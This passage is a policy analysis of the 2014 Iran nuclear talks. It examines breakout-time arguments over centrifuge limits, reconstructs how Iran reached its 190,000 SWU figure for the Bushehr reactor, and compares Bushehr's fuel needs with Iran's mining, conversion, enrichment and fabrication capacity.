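The six powers' offer was lower than either total. By the end of the July talks they were insisting on about 1,500 IR-1s for an extended period, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bridging the Uranium-Enrichment Gap*. Those machines would produce at most 1,500 SWU a year, enough for one research reactor. The offer was defensible if only reactors close to completion counted. But applied strictly, this test would have allowed Iran almost no enrichment in 2014, when the Tehran reactor had its fuel in store and neither of the others was running. Any limit above zero therefore reflected a forecast of future need or a political concession.

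### From capacity to breakout time

The six powers also based their case on how quickly a given plant could enrich enough uranium for a bomb if Iran decided to build one. Making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU, at Holdren's figure of 202 SWU per kilogram. Starting from Iran's 3.4 percent LEU, it takes 1,500 SWU by the Princeton estimate. Dividing each amount by a plant's yearly capacity gives the breakout time in years.

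| Capacity (SWU a year) | Roughly equivalent to | From natural uranium | From 3.4 percent LEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | the 5,060 IR-1s agreed in April 2015 | 13 months | 4 months |
| 10,000 | what Iran was running in 2014 | 6 months | 8 weeks |
| 100,000 | the Princeton estimate for Bushehr | 18 days | 5 days |
| 190,000 | Khamenei's figure | 10 days | 3 days |

These times come from simple division and leave out the two weeks or so needed to reconnect the cascades. For the two large plants, reconnecting the cascades would take longer than enriching the uranium from LEU, which probably explains why Einhorn spoke of "a few weeks" for an industrial-scale plant when the calculated time is only days. The number of machines in the first row comes from the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*.

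Which column applies depends on how much LEU Iran keeps. On the Princeton assumptions, one bomb takes about 1.4 tonnes of LEU in gas form. A plant fuelling a large power reactor would produce that much every two or three weeks, so only the shorter times are realistic for it. The longer times could apply to a small plant if Iran shipped out its LEU or converted it to a form other than gas.

David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, worked through these combinations for a US House subcommittee in November 2014. With the LEU then in stock, his breakout times in *Iranian Nuclear Talks* (Albright, 2014) were close to Princeton's, at three months for 10,000 IR-1s. Cutting the stock of LEU gas to a tonne would lengthen that to six months. With 18,000 machines, Iran would have to hold no LEU at all for breakout to take six months. Albright called this physically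 impossible, because that many machines would make several hundred kilograms of LEU a month.

Some analysts had proposed letting Iran keep 7,000 or 8,000 centrifuges, or more, in return for a near-zero stock of low-enriched uranium (LEU). Albright objected that Iran could turn LEU oxide, the usual form for storage, back into gas within months. He wanted to cut the centrifuges first, to no more than 4,000 IR-1s, and to reduce the stock as well. He estimated that 2,000 to 4,000 IR-1s gave a breakout time of six to twelve months. Dividing the enrichment work needed for a bomb by the centrifuges' annual output gives the same range if each delivers about 0.75 SWU a year.

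### How much time was enough

Albright's ceiling depends on a judgement about how long other governments would need to respond to a breakout. Einhorn listed the steps they would want to take: detect it, resolve any doubts about the evidence, consult one another, press Iran privately, go to the IAEA's board and the Security Council, impose harsh sanctions and, if all that failed, use force. He thought a year would be comfortable, and that six months or even less might be enough.

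He acknowledged that this number was not firm. He told an audience in March that several weeks might be enough if the plan were simply to bomb the plants on detecting a breakout (Brookings' *Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2014)). But an attack before other means had failed would look illegitimate to many governments, which might then stop supporting pressure on Iran. He added that Iran would also weigh its chances of being caught and the consequences, so a breakout time well short of a year could still deter it.

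LobeLog's *An Acceptable Nuclear Deal With Iran*, a reply to Einhorn, disputed his sequence of sanctions before force. It argued that having several months to respond would be useful only if the Security Council wanted to try sanctions first, and that sanctions had never made Iran give way. If the six powers agreed in advance that force was the right response, the Council could act within days. In theory, this would have allowed Iran a much larger plant. But it would also have required Russia and China to commit to a war in advance, so Einhorn's slower sequence seems more realistic.

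The American demand on breakout time seems to have hardened during the spring. Einhorn had written of a minimum of 6 to 12 months, but Kerry told senators on 8 April that the administration would try for more than a year, according to Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014). By June, US officials were calling more than a year the objective, and Our World's *US Demand for Deep Centrifuge Cut Is a Diplomatic Ploy* interpreted this as going beyond what Kerry had suggested. A breakout time of a full year, starting from LEU, corresponds to about 1,500 SWU of capacity, close to the 1,500 IR-1s that the six powers were insisting on in July.

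Einhorn's best-known statement of the limit came on 9 May, two months before Khamenei's speech. Salehi had told an interviewer that Iran needed 30,000 centrifuges on top of the 19,000 it had installed, and had spoken of running Natanz with 50,000 machines fifteen times as efficient as the IR-1. Based on the IR-1's estimated output, that plant would produce between 525,000 and 750,000 SWU a year, several times what Khamenei later named. Einhorn wrote in Brookings' *As Nuclear Talks Intensify, Iran's Approach to Enrichment May Be A Show-Stopper* that if this was Iran's position in the talks, "it is a show-stopper, and Iran must know that".

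In the same passage, Einhorn also set a much lower limit, writing that anything above "a few thousand first-generation centrifuges" would give Iran an unacceptably rapid breakout. By that standard, the 10,000 machines Iran was running were already too many, and a freeze at that level would not be enough.

After the speech, *Iran's Highly Enriched Bargaining Chip* (2014), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), applied the same reasoning to 190,000 SWU. It accepted that a programme of that size could in theory fuel Iran's power stations, but objected that Iran could also use it to build a bomb quickly. CNAS expected that extending the talks would make little difference unless Iran made concessions on enrichment.

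### A small programme or none

Governments and analysts who agreed that a large plant would be dangerous disagreed about whether Iran should have any centrifuges at all. George W. Bush's administration held that Iran should not run even one. According to Einhorn, Barack Obama's administration would have strongly preferred a total ban but concluded that it could not get one, because Iranians of every political camp would see giving up enrichment as a humiliating surrender. Einhorn also argued that Iran could rebuild its plants even if it dismantled them all, because its engineers knew how to build centrifuges. The growth of Iran's programme after talks with European governments broke down in 2005 gave some support to the Obama administration's position.

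The case for allowing Iran no enrichment rested on the consequences of a deal. Jones, in *Washington's Comprehensive Solution to Iran's Nuclear Program Destined to Be Neither*, argued that an agreement would make Iranian enrichment legitimate and eventually leave Iran with a larger programme than it could otherwise have built. Other countries could then claim the same right and come very close to a bomb. Jones wanted to bar all states without nuclear weapons from owning enrichment plants, arguing that inspectors could not otherwise raise the alarm in time. Such a ban would have had the merit of treating Iran like other states without nuclear weapons, but it would also have meant closing the national plants in Japan and Brazil, which a negotiation with Iran alone could not achieve.

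Henderson and Heinonen objected more conditionally. They saw a danger in letting Iran continue any enrichment without a clear sign that it had given up its suspected military ambitions, partly because its engineers would get better at it. The Obama administration's answer was to limit both research on new centrifuges and the number running. Some of its officials also had doubts. In May a senior official wondered to Crisis Group whether the administration had been wrong to recognise Iranian enrichment even implicitly, since Iran now wanted to exercise the right "fully and immediately" (Crisis Group's *Iran and the P5+1* (2014)).

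Israeli officials were among the hardest to persuade. Iran was offering to accept more intrusive inspections in return for keeping more enrichment capacity, but an Israeli official told Crisis Group that this was "not worth much", because Iran could later end the inspections and break out before anyone stopped it. Einhorn defended a strictly limited programme before an Israeli audience at the Institute for National Security Studies. He argued that a deal should be judged against the alternatives, above all military force and attempts to change the regime, rather than against the best imaginable outcome (Einhorn, in *Is a Good Deal Possible*).

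Opponents in Israel and the US Congress influenced the talks without taking part in them. Hibbs thought the drafters of the interim agreement had set it up as a "numbers game" to show these critics that diplomacy would measurably reduce the threat. Any extra centrifuge would then count against the deal in Washington, whatever Iran offered in exchange. The demand for zero enrichment returned in 2025, when the Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* (2025) called it unnecessary and unrealistic.

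The six powers were not equally strict. France took the hardest public line, though it is unclear whom it was speaking for. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reported Foreign Minister Fabius's June remark about a few hundred centrifuges as what Western officials in general wanted, while Egypt Independent said it was unclear whether he meant France or all six powers. A few hundred IR-1s could barely have supplied the Tehran reactor with fuel.

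On 8 July, the day after Khamenei's speech, Fabius told the French parliament that "differences in approach" had appeared between Russia and some of the others, but did not say what they were (Irish, in *France says Russia, other powers have differences over Iran talks*). The European Union's spokesman said the next day that the six were "completely united". But diplomats told Reuters that France and the other Western powers had broadly held out for stricter terms than Russia and China, which both had close trade ties with Iran (Dahl, in *EU says powers united on Iran after France suggests splits*). China's deputy foreign minister, Li Baodong, called on all the parties to be flexible, according to The Iran Primer.

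Moscow may not have wanted Iran to have a large plant, since Russian companies earned money by fuelling Bushehr. Hibbs thought someone would have to compensate them if Iran took over even part of the work. No public statement from July shows Russia or China accepting 190,000 SWU, so the six powers probably differed over how far to cut Iran's capacity.

### Whether breakout time was the right measure

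Hibbs objected to the six powers' reliance on breakout time. In the seventy years since the invention of nuclear weapons, he wrote, states seeking them had mostly done so in secret, through dedicated military programmes, rather than by diverting uranium from plants they had declared to inspectors. Because breakout time covers only declared plants, it might reassure critics without measuring the real threat, and holding to it rigidly could block a sensible deal. Hibbs also criticised Iran's figure, which he said did not "even remotely" reflect practical needs.

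American intelligence had also judged in 2007, with moderate confidence, that Iran would probably use secret sites to make uranium for a weapon. Albright replied that this might have been true then, when Iran had few centrifuges and was secretly building Fordow. The exposure of that plant had made Russia more critical of Iran and sanctions easier to pass. He now thought Iran was more likely to build up its declared plants, which it could always describe as civilian, and decide later how to use them. A low cap would leave Iran with little capacity to start from, whether it used declared or secret plants.

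Albright's answer works for centrifuges that Iran might move from a declared plant to a hidden one, and for the workshops that make them, but it is weaker for new models. He cited an Iranian claim to have begun work on a centrifuge with 16 times the output of the IR-1. About 1,100 of those could match the output of Iran's 18,000 IR-1s in a much smaller building. A cap on the IR-1s at Natanz would not prevent that, which is why both he and Einhorn also wanted inspections that went beyond the IAEA's strongest standard rules. The inspections addressed a different danger from the cap and, unlike the cap, had little to do with how many SWU Iran needed.

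Breakout time was also less exact than it looked. Crisis Group had warned before the talks that breakout time and practical needs were both "subjective and plastic", and a European diplomat told it that the two sides did not agree on how much an IR-1 could do. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* defended an average of one SWU a year per machine, while Glaser and colleagues had found 0.7 in the inspectors' data. For 4,000 machines fed with LEU, that difference alone lengthens the estimated breakout time from four and a half months to more than six. FPRI accepted breakout time as a convenient shorthand, but denied that it was a meaningful threshold. These errors matter when the choice is between 4,000 and 6,000 IR-1s, but hardly at all at 190,000 SWU, because a fiftyfold difference in capacity is much larger than the errors.

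Iranian officials objected to setting limits this way. Khamenei complained in his July speech that the other side was pressing Iran to accept the minimum, when the talks should consider its future needs. Months earlier, Wendy Sherman had testified that the United States saw no need for Arak or Fordow in a civilian programme. Araghchi answered that Iran did not allow foreigners to decide what its people needed: "This decision is ours and relates to our independence." Iran also pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require it to scrap centrifuges.

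The complaint about method is largely fair. Albright derived his limit of 2,000 to 4,000 centrifuges entirely from the time needed to react to a breakout. Einhorn also started from breakout time, then argued that Iran's real needs fit under the resulting limit. In 2014 they did, or nearly did. If Iran had later built all its research reactors, its needs would have risen while the limit stayed the same, because it was based on breakout time.

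Einhorn replied that Iran's history justified the special treatment. The United States and many other governments believed that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons at least until 2003 and had kept the option open since, although American intelligence still judged that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. Albright made the same point by comparing Iran with Japan, whose enrichment plant worried nobody because Japan had no such record.

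Against that background, asking for far more capacity than its reactors needed made Iran look worse. Einhorn told the Iranian negotiators that some observers attributed their demand to a genuine fear of dependence and pressure from critics at home, while others believed Iran wanted to be able to make a bomb's worth of uranium within weeks. He did not claim to know which was right. He was unpersuaded by Iranian spokesmen's argument that announcing a civilian use for the plant proved their peaceful intent.

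Kimball and Davenport accepted that Iran might need more fuel in 15 or 20 years. They would have let its enrichment capacity grow once it had answered the IAEA's questions about past weapons work, built new power reactors, and shown that it could not obtain fuel for them abroad. Iran could hardly have met the last condition, because Russia was willing to supply fuel for every reactor it sold.

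## How much enrichment Bushehr needs

The six powers left Bushehr out of their count, but Iran included it. NuclearEnergy.ir put the need for that reactor alone at 190,738 SWU a year, nearly twice the roughly 100,000 that most outside analysts had estimated. Both figures were for a year's fuel, and nobody disputed the reactor's size, so the difference needs another explanation. The World Nuclear Association's *BUSHEHR 1* lists the reactor at 3,000 megawatts of heat and 915 megawatts of electricity delivered to the grid.

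The Iran Primer treats 190,000 SWU as a conservative figure because NuclearEnergy.ir did not allow for 10 percent waste. Including the waste would raise the need to about 210,000 SWU.

### The estimate of 100,000 SWU

The enrichment capacity Bushehr needs depends on how many tonnes of fuel the reactor takes in a year, how far the uranium is enriched, and how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves in its waste. Glaser and colleagues assumed 27 tonnes a year, enriched to 3.5 percent. They took the tonnage from a figure the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) had published in March 2014.

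Reports from the plant support the figure of 27 tonnes. On 8 July 2014, the Russian news agency TASS reported in *Bushehr NPP No. 1 reaches full capacity after fuel reload* that operators had replaced 54 fuel assemblies after the equivalent of 300 days at full power. Bushehr is a VVER, the Russian version of the pressurised water reactor. According to the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, a present-day VVER holds 163 assemblies, each with more than 500 kg of uranium. The reload therefore replaced about a third of the core, or about 27 tonnes of uranium.

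The next table applies the standard SWU formula to those 27 tonnes at 3.5 percent, changing only the tails assay.

| Tails assay | Enrichment (SWU a year) | Natural uranium (tonnes a year) | Where plants run at about this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 91,000 | 316 | Iran in 2013–14, on the Princeton estimate |
| 0.4% | 98,000 | 269 | Iran, on the Institute for Science and International Security's assumption |
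| 0.3% | 117,000 | 210 | within the usual commercial range |
| 0.2% | 146,000 | 174 | Western plants, typically 0.22% |
| 0.1% | 201,000 | 150 | Russian plants |

The usual commercial range was 0.2 to 0.35 percent, according to Diehl's *Re-enrichment of West European Depleted Uranium Tails in Russia*. The Western and Russian values come from the World Nuclear Association.

The Princeton figure of 100,000 SWU matches a tails assay of about 0.4 percent, close to what Iran's centrifuges were achieving. That assumption was reasonable, but it gives a low answer because a plant that leaves more uranium-235 in its waste does less enrichment work per kilogram of fuel. Running the plant as Western companies do would have taken about 50 percent more enrichment work for the same fuel.

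Other analysts also estimated a need of about 100,000 SWU. Hibbs (2014), in *Iran’s Centrifuges and Bushehr*, gave that figure for a reactor of Bushehr's type running at a normal commercial rate. Lincy and Milhollin (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, got the same figure from the IAEA's fuel-cycle simulation, but with only 21 tonnes of fuel a year. Twenty-one tonnes enriched to 3.5 percent would take 100,000 SWU only if the tails assay were about 0.25 percent. Because Lincy and Milhollin used different inputs from the Princeton group to reach the same total, their agreement confirms the figure less than it appears to.

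François Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Tehran, gave a range of 90,000 to 120,000 SWU for one reactor's fuel (Nicoullaud, in *When Negotiating With Iran, Mind the Russians*). He attributed the difference from Iran's figure to "different modes of calculation", without saying what they were. The World Nuclear Association gives the highest general estimate, about 140,000 SWU for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor using today's more highly enriched fuel, which is still about 50,000 SWU below Iran's figure.

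### Rebuilding 190,000 from Salehi's figures

The Iran Primer's summary of the NuclearEnergy.ir report gives only the result, but says the full report contains step-by-step calculations. Salehi supplied two of the quantities himself. In the television interview that Tasnim reported, he said 190,000 SWU would provide the 30 tonnes of enriched uranium Bushehr needed. In June 2018, after Khamenei had ordered preparations for that capacity, he said it would require 300 tonnes of uranium a year, the state news agency IRNA reported in *190,000 SWUs feasible in 10 months*.

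These numbers work out to 10 kg of natural uranium and 6.3 SWU per kilogram of fuel. Only an enrichment of about 4.5 percent with a tails assay of about 0.29 percent gives both figures. With the tails assay rounded to 0.3 percent, 30 tonnes of fuel requires about 187,000 SWU and 307 tonnes of natural uranium.

This calculation is a reconstruction, not the AEOI's published working, and Salehi gave the two quantities in separate interviews. But it gives ordinary power-reactor fuel made at an ordinary tails assay, which is some reason to think the numbers belong together, since it could easily have produced an absurd result, such as 8 percent fuel. The 300 tonnes alone would be weak evidence, because making 30 tonnes of 3.5 percent fuel at 0.4 percent tails would also use about 300 tonnes, but only 109,000 SWU.

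It is unclear whether Bushehr's fuel was enriched to 4.5 percent. Salehi gave a weight for the fuel but no enrichment level, and Glaser and colleagues assumed 3.5 percent. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran's Bushehr I changes to TVS-2M fuel*, Russia was to begin supplying a new design in 2020, with more uranium in each assembly and a higher burn-up, which is the heat obtained from each kilogram of fuel before it is removed. Higher burn-up generally requires higher enrichment, so 4.5 percent would be a reasonable assumption for the 2020s, after Iran's planned takeover in 2021.

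Salehi's 30 tonnes may also be the weight of uranium dioxide, since the familiar 27 tonnes of uranium makes 30.6 tonnes of the oxide. If so, the uranium would have to be enriched to nearly 5 percent to account for 190,000 SWU. The World Nuclear Association gives 5 percent as the maximum for normal power reactors.

Iran's figure of 190,000 SWU is too high for a year's fuel. It could fit a first core, the full load a new reactor needs before it can start, but Iranian planners do not seem to have been calculating one. Russia had delivered Bushehr's first core by January 2008, and Salehi spoke of 30 tonnes every year, which is the size of a reload. The first core weighed 82 tonnes, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Enriching that much uranium to an average of just under 2.4 percent would take 190,000 SWU at 0.3 percent tails. Such a low average is plausible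 for a first core because operators remove part of it after a single cycle.

### Whether the reactor could use that much fuel

Thirty tonnes of fuel enriched to 4.5 percent contains far more energy than Bushehr can release in a year. More highly enriched fuel lasts longer, so a reactor needs fewer tonnes of it. The handbook chapter *Uranium and Thorium Resources* gives a burn-up of 45 megawatt-days of heat per kilogram for 4 percent fuel and 60 for 5.34 percent fuel. At the same ratio of burn-up to enrichment, 4.5 percent fuel would give about 51.

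Thirty tonnes would then yield about 1.5 million megawatt-days. Bushehr produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, so it would take 500 days at full power to use it all. For the 300 full-power days that TASS reported between reloads, it would need about 18 tonnes, which takes 111,000 SWU at 0.3 percent tails. If it ran at full power every day of the year, it would need about 22 tonnes and 135,000 SWU.

The ratio comes from one set of modern fuel data, and fuel at Bushehr might yield less energy per kilogram. The 2014 reload replaced 27 tonnes after 900,000 megawatt-days, or 33 megawatt-days per kilogram. But that was early in the reactor's life, when the discarded fuel had not spent the usual number of years in the core. For Bushehr to need 30 tonnes a year of fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, Iran would have had to keep discarding fuel with about 40 percent of its usable energy left.

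If Salehi's numbers reflect the original calculation, the most likely mistake is that someone combined the weight of a reload of older, less enriched fuel with the enrichment of newer fuel. Each number is reasonable on its own, but raising the enrichment without reducing the tonnage makes the result much too high. The mistake would not show up in the SWU formula, which does not account for how long fuel lasts.

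### A different answer in centrifuges

Salehi's own comparison with Iran's production at the time implies a lower figure. His 30 tonnes a year was twelve times what Iran was enriching, and twelve times the capacity of its operating centrifuges would be 84,000 to 120,000 SWU. This assumes the same enrichment level and tails, and more highly enriched fuel would require more capacity. Still, scaling up Natanz as it then operated gives a figure close to the outside estimate.

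Kimball and Davenport quote a Reuters report in which an unnamed Iranian official at the Vienna talks said that Iran needed at least 100,000 IR-1 centrifuges for each of its power plants. Lincy and Milhollin's American estimate was slightly higher, at about 126,500 for Bushehr, based on the IR-1's measured output of 0.79 SWU a year.

The two sides' estimates diverged when they converted centrifuges into SWU. At the measured output of 0.79 SWU each, 100,000 IR-1s would supply 79,000 SWU. Salehi rated the IR-1 at "less than two" SWU, and at 1.9 the same machines would supply exactly 190,000. Overrating the IR-1 could therefore explain the whole figure without any unusual assumption about fuel. Hibbs converted 190,000 SWU into about 240,000 of Iran's existing machines, which implies about 0.79 SWU each.

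This explanation is doubtful because the NuclearEnergy.ir report did not rate the IR-1 at nearly 2 SWU. It put Iran's total installed capacity at just over 22,000 SWU, which works out at about 1 SWU per IR-1 after allowing for the more powerful IR-2ms. According to The Iran Primer, the calculation of 190,738 also started from Bushehr's fuel requirements, so a mistaken machine rating should not have affected it. The match with 100,000 machines may be a coincidence.

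### The check against uranium supply

Heinonen's Belfer Center note cites a figure of 160 tonnes of natural uranium a year for Bushehr, which provides an independent check. The AEOI had reported this figure to the Red Book, the survey of uranium resources that the OECD and the IAEA publish together. It is close to the general rule in the World Nuclear Association's overview of about 200 tonnes of uranium oxide, or 170 tonnes of uranium, a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor.

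The amount of uranium available limits how much enrichment can be done. At 0.3 percent tails, 160 tonnes of uranium makes about 20.5 tonnes of 3.5 percent fuel and takes 89,000 SWU. At 0.2 percent tails, it makes 19 tonnes of 4.5 percent fuel and takes 146,000 SWU. Most reasonable combinations of tails and fuel enrichment fall between those totals, so the AEOI's uranium figure supports roughly the range that outside analysts gave, including the World Nuclear Association's 140,000 SWU.

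Salehi's 300 tonnes is nearly twice the Red Book figure for the same reactor, almost the same ratio as 190,000 SWU to 100,000 SWU (1.9). A single overestimate of Bushehr's fuel use would produce both differences, which fits the idea that the Iranian calculation included too many tonnes of enriched fuel.

The 160 tonnes is consistent with 190,000 SWU only if Iran planned to extract much more uranium-235 from its feed. Producing 27 tonnes of 3.5 percent fuel at a tails assay of about 0.115 percent takes 190,000 SWU and 153 tonnes of natural uranium. Russian plants normally operate at a similar tails assay, 0.10 percent. The fuel tonnage matches the AEOI's, the natural uranium nearly matches its figure, and the reactor could use the fuel in about a year.

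The best defence of the Iranian number is that Iran was short of uranium and might have chosen to save it by enriching more and leaving very low tails. Compared with running at 0.3 percent tails, this would save 57 tonnes a year, about a quarter of the feed. But Iran's plants were leaving 0.4 to 0.45 percent in the waste, and Salehi said in 2018 that the plan required 300 tonnes, far more than it would have needed with very low tails.

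| Possible origin of about 190,000 SWU | Natural uranium (tonnes) | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tonnes at 4.5%, tails 0.3% | 307 | Salehi's 30 and 300 tonnes | about 500 days' fuel at full power |
| 27 tonnes at 3.5%, tails 0.115% | 153 | AEOI's 27 tonnes; close to the Red Book's 160 | Iran's actual tails; Salehi's 300 tonnes |
| First core of 82 tonnes at just under 2.4%, tails 0.3% | about 410 | weight of Bushehr's first core | officials spoke of yearly fuel |
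| 100,000 IR-1s at 1.9 SWU each | not specified | official's machine count; Salehi's rating | NuclearEnergy.ir's rating of about 1 SWU |

Salehi's combination seems the most likely because he linked both tonnages directly to 190,000 SWU. It is also the only one that doesn't require guessing what he meant.

### Research reactors, new reactors and commercial plants

Iranian officials did not agree on which reactors the number covered. On 8 July Salehi tied it to Bushehr alone in the remarks that ISNA quoted, but added the Tehran and Arak research reactors in the interview that Iran Watch summarised. NuclearEnergy.ir assigned all of it to Bushehr. It called Arak's needs negligible by comparison and gave no figure for them because that reactor's design was still under negotiation.

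This disagreement hardly affects the total. King's College London put Arak at 1,170 to 2,340 SWU, depending on its design. Adding the Tehran reactor's 830 SWU brings the two research reactors to at most about 3,200 SWU, less than 2 percent of the total. Rounding 190,738 down to 190,000 removed 738 SWU, almost as much as the Tehran reactor used. But the inconsistency suggests that officials were justifying an agreed number rather than adding up the needs of a list of reactors.

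King's College London found that 190,000 SWU, though too high for Bushehr alone, is too low if future power reactors are counted. Each reactor would need 100,000 to 140,000 SWU a year, so the five at the low end of Iran's plans would need 500,000 to 700,000, and the 20 at the high end would need 2 million to 2.8 million. The 190,000 figure is fairly close to what two reactors of Bushehr's size would need, but no Iranian official explained it that way.

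King's College London also noted that 190,000 SWU was very small by world standards. According to the World Nuclear Association, Urenco had 17.9 million SWU of capacity in 2022 and Rosatom had 27.1 million, so Khamenei's plant would have had about 1 percent of Urenco's capacity. In 2023, Urenco approved an expansion of 700,000 SWU at its New Mexico plant. The association quotes spot prices ranging from $60 per SWU in 2016 to $160 in 2010. At those prices, 190,000 SWU would have cost Iran between $11 million and $30 million a year, if sellers had been willing.

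Brazil and Japan, which also have small national enrichment programmes, together had about 100,000 SWU of capacity in 2022. A plant of 190,000 SWU would have had nearly twice their combined capacity, though it would have been very small for a commercial supplier.

### How much of the gap was a mistake

Changing the Princeton inputs to Salehi's one at a time shows how much each contributes to the difference. Producing 27 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, with a tails assay of 0.4 percent, takes 98,000 SWU. Lowering the tails assay to 0.3 percent adds 19,000, then raising the tonnage to 30 adds 13,000, and raising the enrichment to 4.5 percent adds 57,000, for a total of 187,000.

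The lower tails assay is a legitimate choice, and so is richer fuel if the planner also reduces the tonnage to match. That reduction would lower the total to between 111,000 and 135,000 SWU, depending on how many days the reactor ran. On this reconstruction, 13,000 to 37,000 SWU of the difference comes from reasonable assumptions and 52,000 to 76,000 from fuel that Bushehr could not have used. If Iran had instead planned for tails of about 0.115 percent, nearly all of the difference would come from that choice, which would have been ambitious for the plants it had.

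The mistake, if there was one, made little difference to the bomb risk because, as Nicoullaud observed, the exact figure stops mattering for proliferation once capacity passes 100,000 SWU. It mattered more to the negotiations, which had accepted practical needs as the test, because Iran was claiming almost twice what most outsiders thought its only power reactor required.

The full NuclearEnergy.ir report should settle how Iran arrived at the number, if its step-by-step calculation states the tonnage, enrichment and tails assay. The best evidence of Bushehr's actual needs would be the fuel specification in Russia's supply contract, together with the reactor's refuelling records.

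## Whether Iran could make its own reactor fuel

Even an enrichment plant of the right size could not have fuelled Bushehr by itself. Heinonen argued in his Belfer Center note that a fuel supply is limited by its weakest stage, and to do without foreign suppliers Iran would also have needed enough uranium of its own and the capacity to convert it and make it into fuel.

The table compares Bushehr's yearly needs with Iran's capacity at about the time of Khamenei's speech. Most figures for Iran's plants come from the World Nuclear Association. The figure for milling, which extracts uranium from crushed ore, comes from the IAEA's *Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), a country profile that the AEOI compiled.

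| Step | Bushehr's need in a year | Iran's capacity or output |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and milling | 160 tonnes of uranium | one mill with a capacity of 21 tonnes |
| Conversion to gas | 160 tonnes of uranium | one plant with a capacity of 200 tonnes |
| Enrichment | about 100,000 SWU | 7,000 to 10,000 SWU |
| Conversion to oxide powder | about 27 tonnes | 2.3 tonnes in total by November 2015 |
| Fabrication | about 54 assemblies of over 500 kg each | fuel for research reactors only |

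### Uranium

Heinonen's production figure was too high. He gave 70 tonnes a year for the two milling sites, which is almost exactly their combined nominal capacity of 21 tonnes at Bandar Abbas and 50 at Ardakan. But according to the IAEA profile, Ardakan began operating in 2017, a year after Bandar Abbas closed. In 2014 Iran could therefore produce at most 21 tonnes a year, about an eighth of what Bushehr needed.

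His figure for reserves, however, may have been too low for the country as a whole, because the 1,000 tonnes covered only the deposits that supplied those two mills. World Nuclear News' *Iran announces start-up of uranium mine* reports that a later edition of the Red Book lists 4,316 tonnes of "reasonably assured" uranium in Iran and 5,535 tonnes of "inferred" uranium, a less certain category. The World Nuclear Association puts the recoverable part at about 8,400 tonnes, which would last Bushehr more than 50 years at 160 tonnes a year.

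The mines Iran has opened contain much less. Albright, Burkhard and Tervo (2024), in *New Indications for Iran’s Lack of Domestic Uranium Resources*, give about 860 tonnes for Saghand, 84 for Gachin and 650 for Narigan, which opened in 2023. Together these would supply Bushehr for ten years. Saghand's ore is about 0.055 percent uranium, so Iran would have to mine nearly 300,000 tonnes of it a year to fuel one reactor.

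Albright and colleagues estimate that Bushehr needs more uranium, about 215 tonnes a year, because internal plant documents list its fuel as about 4 percent enriched. But they combine 29 tonnes of fuel a year with a planned burn-up of almost 50 megawatt-days per kilogram, and burning that much fuel to that level would release more heat than the reactor can produce in a year. At that burn-up, 22 tonnes of fuel would be enough, and the uranium needed falls back to about 163 tonnes.

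In July 2023 Iran announced that its deposits were larger than it had thought and that it would open six more mines. Albright and colleagues doubted that so many significant deposits had gone unnoticed in surveys since the 1990s. The 2024 Red Book repeats Iran's claim of much larger reserves, as Tirone (2025) reports in *Iran’s expanded uranium mining hints at much bigger reserves*, and projects that output could rise from about 21 tonnes a year to 71. Even at 71 tonnes, Iran would produce only what Heinonen thought it was producing in 2014, which is less than half of Bushehr's need.

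The high price of Iranian uranium was a weaker objection to making fuel domestically than the shortage. At Heinonen's prices, using Iranian instead of imported uranium would have added about $3 million to $11 million a year to Bushehr's fuel bill. NuclearEnergy.ir put the cost of an idle reactor at $200 million a year, so a government that really feared being cut off could reasonably have paid the difference. A full comparison would also include the cost of building and running the centrifuge plant and the fuel factory, but there seems to be no good public estimate of that.

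Iran could also have imported uranium and enriched it at home, as it had been doing. According to the World Nuclear Association, almost all the uranium in its enrichment plants came from 450 tonnes bought from South Africa decades earlier. In January 1995 Iranian and Russian officials planned a contract for another 2,000 tonnes, as recorded in Iran Watch's *Protocol of Negotiations Between Iran and Russia, Signed by Mikhailov and Amrollakhi* (1995). That uranium would have fuelled Bushehr for twelve years, but Iran does not seem to have received it.

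Heinonen replied that a country unable to buy enrichment would probably have trouble buying uranium too. His argument gained some support in 2017, when Iran proposed to buy 950 tonnes of uranium from Kazakhstan and needed the six powers' approval under the 2015 deal. Still, natural uranium is fairly easy to stockpile while the market is open, and ten years' supply for Bushehr would have cost about $100 million at the 2014 price.

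### Conversion and enrichment

Iran came closest to meeting Bushehr's needs in conversion, the step that turns milled uranium into gas for the centrifuges. Its plant at Isfahan had enough nominal capacity for the reactor, though not for the 300 tonnes a year that Salehi later mentioned. But in the ten years to November 2014 it made only 550 tonnes of gas, containing about 370 tonnes of uranium, or a little over two years' supply for Bushehr. A lack of uranium to convert may explain much of the low output.

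The gap in enrichment was much larger. Hibbs calculated that enriching the uranium for a quarter of Bushehr's fuel would take somewhat more than all the centrifuges Iran had installed. Iran would also have had to keep replacing machines, since IR-1s normally fail at a rate of about 10 percent a year, according to the World Nuclear Association. A plant of 100,000 SWU would need at least 100,000 IR-1s, so Iran would have had to replace 10,000 or more each year, about as many as it was running in 2014. Better centrifuges would reduce that number if they proved more reliable.

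Iran opened a plant at Isfahan in 2014 to turn the enriched gas into oxide powder, but by November 2015 the plant had produced less than a tenth of the powder needed to fuel Bushehr for a year.

### Fabrication and the Russian design

Salehi said in autumn 2013 that a factory for power-reactor fuel would soon be fully operational. Hibbs replied that even if the factory was ready, Iran could not make Bushehr's fuel because Russia had not licensed it to. Iran lacked the rights to the design of the fuel assemblies and the structures that hold them in the core, and to the fuel's chemical and physical specifications. It also had no quality-assurance programme for power-reactor fuel.

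In July 2014 he went further, arguing that Iran would lack the necessary plants, experience and rights throughout any final agreement. He thought the engineers running the programme knew this, even if the country's clerical leaders did not. Iran could enrich as much as it liked, but "without Russian cooperation that won’t translate into fuel supply security for Bushehr" (Hibbs).

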